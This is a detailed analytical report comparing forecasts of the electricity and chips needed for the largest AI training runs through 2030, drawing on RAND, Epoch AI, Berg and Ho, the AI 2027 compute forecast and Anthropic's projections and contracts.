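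If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as EPRI assumes, RAND's global total implies about 160 GW for AI there, more than five times Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW (calculated here). Epoch AI based its figure on power companies' plans and RAND based its total on the growth of chip factories, and in early 2025 those two industries expected very different growth.

RAND's power estimates for a single site follow the growth of training computation instead. They rise eightfold between 2028 and 2030, or 2.8 times a year, while the world total grows 1.7 times a year. If training runs stopped getting longer, that rise would result from computation growing fourfold a year and efficiency improving 1.4 times a year (this report's calculations). The 2028 estimate looks low, since xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis already needed about 300 MW two months after RAND published.

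Even in 2030, the site would use only 2.4 percent of the world's AI power. If the largest run instead used 26 percent, Epoch AI's figure, it would get 85 GW, close to Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. The 2.4 percent and 85 GW figures are this report's calculations.

### Nine gigawatts for the leading supercomputer

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses data on about 500 actual systems from 2019 to early 2025. To be included, a system had to use AI chips, stand on a single campus and, when it started up, have at least 1 percent of the leading system's computing speed. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

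The computing speed of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, contributing about equally to the increase. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power use by 2.0, while energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34. The extrapolation applies these rates to Colossus, the leading system in March 2025.

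| Date | H100e | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

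The 9 GW figure is imprecise because it depends heavily on the growth rate. The study's more exact rate, a doubling every 13 months, gives 8.6 GW, while a doubling every 12 months would give 11.4 GW. The 90 percent confidence interval for power growth is 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, which gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW (all four results are calculated here). That range is close to the 4 to 16 GW that *Power demands of frontier AI training* (Epoch AI, August 2025) gives for one training run.

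The forecast depends even more on its starting point than on its growth rate. Nine months before Colossus reached 200,000 chips, the leading system in the dataset was a Meta cluster with about 25,000 chips and 40 MW. Growth at the same rate from that cluster would give only 1.9 GW in 2030 (calculated here). So the forecast assumes that Colossus was on the trend rather than years ahead of it.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. These gaps distort totals more than growth rates, as long as the same kinds of systems are missing every year. But the rates are based on only 57 systems, so a few undisclosed machines could change them. The computing speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7 times a year, faster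 than that of government and university systems. At that rate, the leading system in 2030 would have about 37 million H100e (calculated here).

A 9 GW machine also doesn't necessarily mean a 9 GW training run. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The gap was smaller for Grok 3, which used at least half as many chips as Colossus had a month after the model's release. But developers can also combine machines for a single run, as OpenAI reportedly did for GPT-4.5.

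On computing, the study agrees closely with Epoch AI's earlier one. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, 20 million H100e would complete a 2e29 FLOP run in about 145 days. Epoch AI's 6 GW run takes about 216 days, and the two runs would use almost the same total electricity (calculated here). The difference between Epoch AI's 6 GW and the study's 9 GW is therefore mostly due to how long each run lasts.

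*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also considers whether the trends can continue. Two million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of 2030 production. The $200 billion for hardware, plus about $90 billion for the buildings, seems affordable next to OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion on its Stargate project over four years. Hardware and buildings together come to $32 billion per gigawatt, about three times Aschenbrenner's price for 2030 (calculated here). Power is harder to secure. According to the study, 2 GW in 2028 is likely feasible, but 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses, so companies may have to divide training among several sites.

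The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning and completion, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown applies mainly to a developer's total computing capacity, so training runs could keep growing on trend for longer if developers gave them a larger share of it.

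### A national project by the end of 2027

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a US government project could reach 2e29 FLOP sooner, by the end of 2027, if it pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent up to 0.8 percent of GDP a year (about $244 billion). NASA received the same share of GDP at the peak of the Apollo program.

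They calculated the size of the run in two ways. Three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2e29 FLOP if chip prices improve by 30 percent a year from their 2025 level. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American customers gives 27 million H100e, which they convert to about 3e29 FLOP in 100 days. With 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the usual formula gives 1.9e29 FLOP for that many chips (calculated here), which is closer to their headline figure. The 27 million H100e would be about eleven times as many as the leading supercomputer would have on trend at the end of 2027 (calculated here).

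Berg and Ho's power estimate of 7.4 GW is probably too low. It works out to 274 watts per H100e (calculated here), half of what Dean expects for the average chip made in 2027. Their assumptions include 40 percent utilization, so they seem to have counted only 40 percent of the chips' power. But chips waiting for data still draw most of their power. At full power, the project would need 18.5 GW (also calculated here). The 8.8 GW of gas plants planned for 2027, which they argued could supply the whole cluster, would cover less than half of that.

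Berg and Ho did not predict that such a project would happen. They noted that a war over Taiwan might both prompt one and cut off its chips, and that developers need test runs, which money can't speed up much, before training at a much larger scale. They assumed a single site because that is the hardest case for power. A project using several sites would have a better chance of finding 18.5 GW, and most of the chips would already be in data centers around the country.

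## AI 2027: a supply model that ends in December 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the scenario starts from chip production, whereas RAND and Epoch AI mostly started from past growth. Dean estimates how many AI chips the world can make, then what share one company gets, then what share of those it uses for training. In late 2027, the forecast has a leading company with about 10 GW of chips, and its largest training run needs less than 2 GW (our calculation).

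### How fast factories can make chips

Dean splits the growth of chip output into two rates. The computing speed of a given area of chip improves 1.35 times a year, and factories turn out 1.65 times more chip area:

**1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25**

World output in H100e therefore grows by a factor of about 2.25 a year, and the total stock grows about as fast because new chips soon outnumber old ones.

The first rate is Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was expected to be six times as fast as the H100 and in wide use by 2027. But each Rubin chip would contain about 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per unit of silicon area would rise 2.5 times in three years, or 1.35 times a year.

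The second rate depends on the slowest step in manufacturing. An AI chip needs silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of very fast memory chips) and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to the memory. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips took up at most 3 percent of the TSMC production lines suited to them in 2023. Output could double every year until 2027 and still need only about 40 percent of those lines.

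Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. TSMC's packaging capacity and the memory capacity of SK Hynix, the largest memory supplier, both grew by a factor of 2.5 from 2023 to 2024, but the companies expected growth of only about 1.6 times a year after that. Dean expected them to double capacity every year instead, but divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller memory stacks. The result is growth of 1.65 times a year, close to the companies' own projections.

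| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for a given chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| H100e made | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| World stock at year's end (H100e) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Data center power per H100e | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
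| Power for all AI data centers | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| Spending on AI data centers | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

Factories would make 60 million of the 100 million H100e in 2027, so a six-month delay to the whole schedule would cut that December's total to about 67 million (calculated here).

The power figures are based on efficiency improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, another Epoch AI trend. Dean expects about 50 GW of the world total to be in the United States, or around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity.

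### From the world's chips to one company's fleet

OpenAI had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024. Dean expects the leading company's share to grow about 1.5 times a year and reach 15 to 20 percent by December 2027. Because the world stock is growing too, the company's fleet would grow 3.4 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI's 460,000 H100e would grow to 18 million in three years (calculated here), within Dean's range of 15 to 20 million. Dean puts the fleet's power at around 10 GW.

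Much of the increase comes out of smaller users' share. Other US companies go from 23 percent of the world's AI computing to 11 percent. Microsoft, which rents chips to OpenAI, raises the share it owns from 13 to 18 percent. The leading company also starts building its own data centers in late 2026 and spends about $90 billion to acquire 6 percent of the world's AI computing. Dean uses OpenAI as the example but says the projection could describe any of the top one to three companies.

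OpenAI's plans are similar. The company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

### Training gets a smaller share

These are Dean's estimates of how the leading company divides its computing, in percent:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
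| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Generating training data | 20 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 6 | 14 | 35 |
| Running AI researchers | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Serving customers | 33 | 28 | 20 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The change in 2027 follows from the scenario, in which AI becomes able to do the work of researchers. The company then has plenty of labor but too few chips to test its ideas, so most of the new capacity goes to experiments. Only 6 percent goes to running the AI researchers, because running more of them would leave less capacity for each one's experiments. The company also delays releasing its best models because they are more useful for its own research, and customers get a smaller share.

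Training compute keeps growing, but slowly, from an average of 1.6 million H100e in 2026 to 3 million in the last quarter of 2027, while compute for experiments grows from 240,000 to more than 5 million (all calculated here). Dean gives security as one reason for not spreading training over more chips, because the company would have to copy the model to more locations.

Dean gives the scenario's models the names Agent-0 to Agent-4. The last two columns are calculated here, using Dean's power per H100e for the year in which most of the training takes place:

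| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Training's share of that | Training FLOP | H100e in training | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 1e27 | 240,000 | 0.2 GW |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 to Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4e27 | 650,000 | 0.5 GW |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 to Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2e28 | 1.9 million | 1.3 GW |
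| Agent-3 | Mar to Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 1e28 more | 2.3 million | 1.3 GW |
| Agent-4 | Aug to Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 1e28 more | 2.9 million | 1.6 GW |

Agent-3 and Agent-4 build on the model the company trained in 2026 instead of being trained from scratch. In 2027 the company stops doing large pre-training runs, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and spends nearly all its training capacity on improving the 2026 model. By December 2027, training that model and its successors has taken about 4e28 FLOP in total (calculated here).

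Agent-2 is the largest single run, and its numbers can be rebuilt from the table. The first step is the number of chips:

**38 million H100e × 14% × 36% ≈ 1.9 million H100e**

From the beginning of April 2026 to the middle of March 2027 is about 350 days, or 3.0e7 seconds. At 35 percent utilization, the training identity gives

**1.9e6 × 1e15 × 0.35 × 3.0e7 ≈ 2e28 FLOP**

Dean uses several utilization figures, from 20 percent for the later stages of training to 40 percent in some of the charts. Any utilization from 30 to 40 percent gives a total that rounds to 2e28. At 700 watts per H100e, the run's chips draw about 1.3 GW. The company's whole fleet at that time is 5.3 million H100e and draws 3.7 GW, so the run uses a little over a third of it. The calculations in this paragraph and the two before it are this report's own, based on Dean's inputs.

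The largest run could be smaller than this. The 36 percent covers all of the company's training, and Dean in effect assigns it to one model at a time, so a company that trained several models at once would have less for each. The largest site could also have well under 1.3 GW of training chips, because Dean expects developers to spread their largest runs over perhaps two or three data centers.

### What depends on the scenario

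Dean labels the production and distribution estimates "uncertain but informed" and the usage estimates "exploratory". Dean also gives the part on training runs and power the "informed" label, but its run sizes rely on the exploratory estimates. In the summary, Dean counts this part among those that depend on the scenario.

The production estimates include one assumption from the scenario, that AI would help design specialized chips. Dean therefore raised the 2027 chip speed from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without that adjustment, the world stock would be about 95 million H100e instead of 100 million (calculated here).

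The leading company's share depends on the scenario more than Dean's labels suggest. The company needs enough money to rent or buy a fifth of the world's AI chips, and Dean projects that its computing costs will rise to $100 billion in 2027. Its projected revenue of $140 billion that year would cover them, and comes largely from AI agents good enough to replace remote workers. Dean, who comments on the forum LessWrong as romeo, wrote there that *AI 2027* describes a single plausible course of events on the fast side of what its authors expected, and that $140 billion might be too high as an unconditional median.

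Slower AI progress would therefore leave the company with less money for chips, but also with less reason to move them from training to experiments. If training kept its 40 percent share through the last quarter of 2027, it would use 6 million H100e and about 3.3 GW, twice as much as in the scenario (calculated here). But if the company's share of the world's chips also stayed near 9 percent, as in the Agent-1 row, the largest run would be about the same size as in the scenario.

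### Nesov's objection about Rubin

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, thought the timing of Nvidia's chips would make growth less smooth than in Dean's charts. Rubin would follow Blackwell by one and a half to two years, so the first models trained on it would come in late 2026 at the earliest, and more likely in 2027. Until then, companies would have to use Blackwells, and they would hesitate to build very large clusters of them shortly before a chip twice as fast came out. Nesov expected training runs of at most 1e28 FLOP in late 2026, which would take 2 GW of Blackwells, and thought runs of more than 1e28 to 4e28 FLOP were very unlikely by late 2027.

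The doubling is Nesov's own estimate for 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia had announced a 3.3-fold gain at 8-bit precision, but a Rubin rack has the same number of processor dies as a Blackwell rack, and Blackwell's dies were already almost as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Nesov expected a 1.4-fold gain from denser transistors and perhaps another 1.4-fold gain from running them faster.

Dean agreed with most of this in the reply. Dean's forecast also has Rubin twice as fast as Blackwell for the same chip area, with the first Rubins in use in early 2027. An early version of Agent-2 reaches 1e28 FLOP in late 2026. Dean had assumed that the chips would also get 20 percent larger, which Nesov considered impossible. That matters little here because the production model counts chip area, so smaller chips would mean more of them.

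They differed more over late 2027. Nvidia planned a larger chip, Rubin Ultra, about a year after Rubin, and Nesov thought companies would wait for it instead of rushing to build 4 GW of ordinary Rubins. Dean had written the forecast before Nvidia published that plan, and agreed that it was a reason to wait. But in the scenario, automated researchers urgently need chips for experiments by then, so a company would buy whatever was available. Outside the scenario, Nesov's argument seems stronger, though a pause would affect the size of the run in a given month more than the trend over several years.

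### The authors' grades for 2025 and 2026

In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, with compute growth mostly on schedule. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned compute, so counting every prediction equally gives compute more weight and raises the average pace to 75 percent.

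The largest training run may have been an exception. The authors' best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they stressed that they were very unsure because companies reveal so little about their training. On Dean's schedule, Agent-1's training should have been nearly finished, using four times as much computation as Agent-0's. If the guess was right, companies had the chips that Dean expected but used them for other things, so Dean's estimate for training was too high well before 2027.

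AI Futures Project also found that revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, which supports the assumption that a leading company could pay for a growing share of the world's chips. But the leading US company was only zero to two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. A close race makes it less likely that one company will end up with 20 percent of the world's chips.

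A later review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. It adds little about training runs because it drops the late-2025 compute predictions from the comparison. The authors also hadn't updated the compute data in their own model since December 2025, and one of them had since come to expect more investment in AI.

### Extending the model to 2030

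Dean's published forecast stops in December 2027 and gives no figure for 2030. Dean expects that after 2027, AI chips will use so much of TSMC's most advanced capacity that wafers will become the bottleneck, slowing annual growth in chip production from 1.65x to around 1.25x. The rough extension to 2030 is this report's own calculation, based on that slowdown.

The extension assumes that production grows by a factor of 1.25 a year from 2027 and that Dean's other two trends continue, with the speed of a given chip area growing by a factor of 1.35 a year and energy efficiency by a factor of 1.26. Chips keep the efficiency they had when new, so their power has to be calculated separately for each year of manufacture.

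| Year of manufacture | Chip area (H100-sized chips) | Speed for a given area | H100e made | Power per H100e | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (Dean) | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 550 W | 33 GW |
| 2028 | 31 million | 3.2 | 101 million | 437 W | 44 GW |
| 2029 | 39 million | 4.4 | 171 million | 346 W | 59 GW |
| 2030 | 49 million | 5.9 | 288 million | 275 W | 79 GW |

The four years add up to 620 million H100e and 216 GW. Dean assumes chips last about four years, so those made in 2026 would be due to retire in late 2030. Keeping them would bring the total to 233 GW. A reasonable round figure for the world is 225 GW.

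If the leading company still has 20 percent of that, its fleet draws 45 GW. Training takes 20 percent of the fleet if the company keeps the priorities of late 2027, and 40 percent if it returns to those of 2024 to 2026:

**225 GW × 20% × 20% = 9 GW**

**225 GW × 20% × 40% = 18 GW**

A single run in late 2030 would therefore need very roughly 9 to 18 GW and use 25 to 50 million H100e. Dean's rule of thumb on LessWrong is that one H100 performs about 1e21 FLOP a month at 40 percent utilization. At that rate, Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP run would take eight months on 25 million H100e and four months on 50 million.

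The true uncertainty is wider than this range, which reflects only uncertainty about training's share of the fleet. Dean has already offered competing values for one of the other assumptions. Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that training computation will grow only about 1.4 times a year once companies stop raising their spending, because it can then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Dean replied with a supply-based estimate in which production grows 1.3 times a year and chip speed only 1.2 times.

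The AI Futures Project has also produced two different world totals. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026), who adapted its forecast for a scenario called *Europe 2031*, report that the project's April 2025 spreadsheet reached 435 GW for all AI by 2030. That is well above the extension's 225 GW and closer to what the model gives if production growth doesn't slow after 2027. In a May 2026 draft, Juijn and colleagues gave 300 GW as the project's newer, then unpublished, estimate.

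| Assumption changed | World total | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 GW | 9 to 18 GW |
| Production keeps growing 1.65 times a year | 385 GW | 15 to 31 GW |
| Production grows 1.3 times and chip speed 1.2 times a year | 196 GW | 8 to 16 GW |
| Energy efficiency improves 1.2 times a year | 245 GW | 10 to 20 GW |
| Energy efficiency improves 1.4 times a year | 187 GW | 7 to 15 GW |
| Leading company has 10 percent of the world's chips | 225 GW | 4.5 to 9 GW |
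| AI Futures Project's 2025 world total | 435 GW | 17 to 35 GW |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 world total | 300 GW | 12 to 24 GW |

Chip production matters more than efficiency in this table, and there are good reasons to expect its growth to slow. Juijn and colleagues expect a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and estimate that growth in AI capacity will fall from about 2.2 times a year in 2026 to 1.25 times by 2031. They still project about 370 GW for 2031. They start from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure for that date, and their slowdown is gradual, while the extension's takes full effect in 2028. Both differences suggest that the extension's world total is too low.

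In the extension, the training run uses an average mix of the company's chips, but a developer would probably use its newest ones for its largest run. If all the chips were from 2030, the same 25 to 50 million H100e would need only 7 to 14 GW.

Money is less of an obstacle here than in Aschenbrenner's forecast. If an H100e costs $15,000 in 2027, as Dean estimates, and the cost then falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, the chips and data centers added worldwide in 2030 will cost about $1.6 trillion. That is a fifth of the $8 trillion a year in Situational Awareness, and about 60 percent more than Dean expects the world to spend in 2027.

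## Anthropic: 5 gigawatts for one model, first by 2027 and then by 2028

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the only forecaster in this comparison that trains frontier models. It published two projections in 2025. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 6, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027, training one frontier model would take networked computing clusters drawing about 5 GW. *Build AI in America*, published in July, projected 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028.

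| | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One training run in 2027 | about 5 GW | 2 GW |
| One training run in 2028 | no figure | 5 GW |
| Where the run takes place | networked clusters | data centers |
| Power for all AI in the United States | target of 50 GW more by 2027 | at least 50 GW by 2028 |

The July paper doesn't mention the March submission's 2027 date or explain the change, but its construction schedule suggests a possible reason. Anthropic says a gigawatt-scale data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, so developers need permits by 2026 to operate by 2028. By the same reasoning, a 5 GW cluster for 2027 would have needed permits in 2025, the year of the submission.

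Anthropic's wording also changed. In March it described what a frontier model "will require", but in July it described what it expected to use if the United States "unlocks its energy sector's potential". Anthropic may have lowered its estimate of how much power will be available without changing its estimate of how much a model needs.

The growth rate in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* implies a cluster of about 3.2 GW in 2027 (calculated here), less than Anthropic projected in March but more than it projected in July. The July figures are still about a year ahead of the leading machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

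### One site or several

"Networked clusters" could be on several campuses. The July paper mostly assumes that a run needs one very large data center, because companies then trained the largest models primarily within single data centers. It therefore recommends that the government help deliver power to several specific places.

Supplying 5 GW is much harder at a single site. The largest US nuclear plants produce 4 to 4.5 GW, and Anthropic thought it would be difficult to build 5 GW of generation next to one data center by 2028. It wanted at least some of the power to come through the grid, which would require utilities to cut the usual four-to-six-year wait for connecting new power plants to two or three years.

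### How the July paper gets to 50 gigawatts

Anthropic bases its figure for all US AI on other organizations' forecasts for 2028. It cites a 2023 forecast from the equipment maker Schneider Electric and three newer, larger ones, including one from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center.

| Forecast | Date | What it covers | Power in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric | 2023 | AI data centers worldwide | 14 to 19 GW |
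| SemiAnalysis | March 2024 | Critical IT power for AI worldwide | about 80 GW, including 56 GW in the US |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | All US data centers | 74 to 132 GW |
| RAND | January 2025 | All AI worldwide | 117 GW |

Anthropic introduces the last three as examples "from this year", but only RAND's dates from 2025. It notes that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Half of RAND's total is about 58 GW (calculated here), and SemiAnalysis' US figure is 56 GW even without cooling. The Lawrence Berkeley range includes data centers that don't run AI, though Anthropic expects AI to use most of the power. "At least 50 GW" is therefore a fairly cautious reading of these forecasts. But the forecasts were far from stable, since RAND's world total is six to eight times Schneider Electric's from two years earlier (calculated here).

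Anthropic thinks the United States also needs the 50 GW to keep pace with global growth, and says in the paper that the country is not on track to supply it.

Anthropic's estimate for a single run leads to a similar total. If a handful of companies each train a frontier model with 5 GW, together they use 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. Serving users takes about the same amount of power or more, which brings the total to at least 40 to 50 GW (calculated here).

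This sum does not separately count research experiments or the generation of training data. In Dean's estimates for 2026, training runs use 40 percent of a leading company's computing. At that share, a company with a 5 GW run would need 12.5 GW in all, and four or five such companies would need 50 to 63 GW (calculated here). The omission therefore does not undermine the total, provided that four or five companies train at that scale at the same time.

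### Where the 5 gigawatts comes from

Anthropic bases its estimate of the size of one run on unpublished internal projections. It says these agree with what leading developers and other experts expect for 2028 to 2030, and cites two sources for those expectations.

One is an October 2024 article by the law firm DLA Piper, which Anthropic's footnote cites for the expectations of "leading AI companies". The other is *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, which Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote for the think tank IFP in the same month. They expected the largest clusters to need about 5 GW by 2030, not 2028, and to be spread over several campuses. So their forecast supports only the later end of Anthropic's range, and it doesn't support the idea that a single data center would need 5 GW.

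Fist and Datta start from training computation, which they say grows fivefold a year. Developers have achieved part of that growth through longer runs and higher utilization. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 but needed a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and utilization rose from 20 to 33 percent. Fist and Datta calculate that even perfect utilization and 14-month runs would reduce the necessary cluster speed by only another factor of 11. That would offset 18 months of growth in computation, after which developers would have to build bigger clusters.

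This argument shows that clusters must get faster, but the 5 GW figure comes mainly from companies' plans. IFP pairs it with a million or more chips, which is up to 5 kW per chip, about three times what an H100 needs (calculated here). Either each chip would have to draw much more power than an H100, or there would have to be several million chips.

The most important of those plans was the reported Microsoft and OpenAI supercomputer, from which Epoch AI also took its upper limit of 5 GW for one campus. OpenAI also showed the White House a proposal for a 5 GW data center, which Data Center Dynamics published. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* cast doubt on such plans because most gigawatt projects were still being planned and few US sites could support even 1 GW. Anthropic's agreement with its sources is weak evidence because they may all reflect the ambitions of the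 same few companies.

IFP also gives some of the evidence for the claim about serving users. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times as much computation to train a model can cut the computation needed to run it by up to a factor of ten. Total cost is therefore lowest when training and running models take roughly equal shares of computation. From 2019 to 2021, about 60 percent of Google's AI computing went to running models.

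### A forecast in a policy proposal

The 5 GW figure is worth taking seriously even though Anthropic hasn't published how it derived it, because the company knows its own chip orders and has internal research on how models improve with more computation.

But both documents ask the government to act, and a large number makes the request more persuasive. In March, Anthropic warned that without enough power, developers might move abroad and expose their models to theft. In July, it proposed building on federal land, faster environmental reviews and, as a last resort, legal orders forcing utilities to connect data centers. The 2028 date also supports the request, because new permitting rules could still help a cluster due then but could have done little for one due in 2027.

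In an appendix, Anthropic gives "notional" targets, which it says are not forecasts, for projects on federal land if the government adopts its proposals. Data centers and transmission lines would be ready by early 2028 and solar plants by January 2028, but gas and geothermal plants would not be ready until late that year. The gas schedule leaves out the years-long wait for turbines. A 5 GW run in 2028 would therefore depend heavily on solar power, batteries and the existing grid, or on generators already ordered.

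### What Anthropic has contracted since

Anthropic's later announcements and contracts concern its total capacity. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York, built with the cloud company Fluidstack and due to open during 2026. It mentioned "gigawatts of power" but gave no number. At Diamandis' price of $50 billion per gigawatt, the money would buy 1 GW with chips, or about 3 GW without them (calculated here).

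Much larger deals followed in 2026. Amazon agreed to provide up to 5 GW. Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips (TPUs), will supply about 3.5 GW of them from 2027 through 2031, according to InterCapital. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* instead puts the agreement with Google and Broadcom at 5 GW. Anthropic also rents the Colossus clusters from SpaceX until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

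Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had committed to about 15 GW from these and more than a dozen other suppliers. Parekh cites projections by the construction newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's fleet will reach 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) expects more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, and reports that Broadcom expects 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028.

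These totals are higher than the July paper implied. A leading company would have needed at least 10 GW in 2028, with 5 GW for training and at least as much for serving users. Anthropic is now on course for at least 15 GW, though not necessarily all in the United States.

Anthropic's October prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed $417 billion of computing contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). By November 10, total obligations had reached $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026.

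An analyst whom Parekh cites estimates that a 330 MW site costs Anthropic roughly $200 million a month to lease, including chips. At that rate, $70.7 billion would lease nearly 10 GW for a year (calculated here), close to Measured AI's figure for 2027. The comparison is rough because some of the money buys equipment outright or pays for capacity that opens later.

Anthropic could still end up with less capacity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments, about a quarter, are conditional or come with a right to terminate. Much of the capacity also hasn't opened yet. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

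Access to power can also limit Anthropic's expansion, according to its November 2 filing, and the company has reportedly taken over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal*, 2026). That is $2,000 per kilowatt (calculated here), twice what Aschenbrenner expected entire gas plants to cost. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company, but the generators would power only about a third of a 5 GW run.

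### How much of the fleet one run could use

None of these contracts sets the size of a training run, but they make the July projection look more attainable than the March one. A 2 GW run would use 21 percent of Measured AI's projected fleet for 2027, and a 5 GW run would use about a third of the fleet for 2028. The March projection of 5 GW in 2027 would use 53 percent of that year's fleet (all three shares are calculated here). For comparison, the largest run in Dean's scenario uses a little over a third of the leading company's fleet. If the fleet projections are for the end of each year, the fleet would be smaller during the run and the shares would be higher.

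Anthropic's capacity is also spread across many sites and several kinds of chips. Its newest site, in Louisiana, starts with 330 MW and may grow to 1 GW. In September 2026, Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to 1 GW from another developer, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. At sites of this size, a 5 GW run would need at least five campuses, which fits the "networked clusters" described in March better than the single data center described in July. If all those campuses had to use TPUs, the run would take half of the 10 GW that Broadcom expects to supply in 2028.

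A very large run would also take up capacity that could serve paying customers. Parekh reports an estimate that Anthropic could earn $1.3 billion a month from the Louisiana site if it used the whole site to serve them. At the same revenue per gigawatt, a four-month run on 5 GW would forgo about $79 billion (calculated here), while Anthropic projects $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue for the whole of 2028. The lost revenue would probably be smaller, because Anthropic might not find customers for that much extra capacity at current prices. So far, Anthropic has been willing to put training first. It projected that training would cost more than twice as much as serving users in 2026.

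## Epoch AI and EPRI: 4 to 16 gigawatts for one training run in 2030

EPRI's August 2025 forecast, led by Joshua You and David Owen of Epoch AI, expects the largest training run to need 1 to 2 GW of peak facility power by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI also published the growth rates, data and code behind the forecast, so a reader can redo nearly every step, whereas Anthropic has not shown how it arrived at 5 GW.

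Epoch AI and EPRI estimate the growth in power by dividing the growth in training computation by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency. They took each rate from past data, then adjusted two of the three for developments they expected.

| Growth per year | In the past | Assumed to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 4.2x since 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26x to 1.4x | 1.33x to 1.52x |
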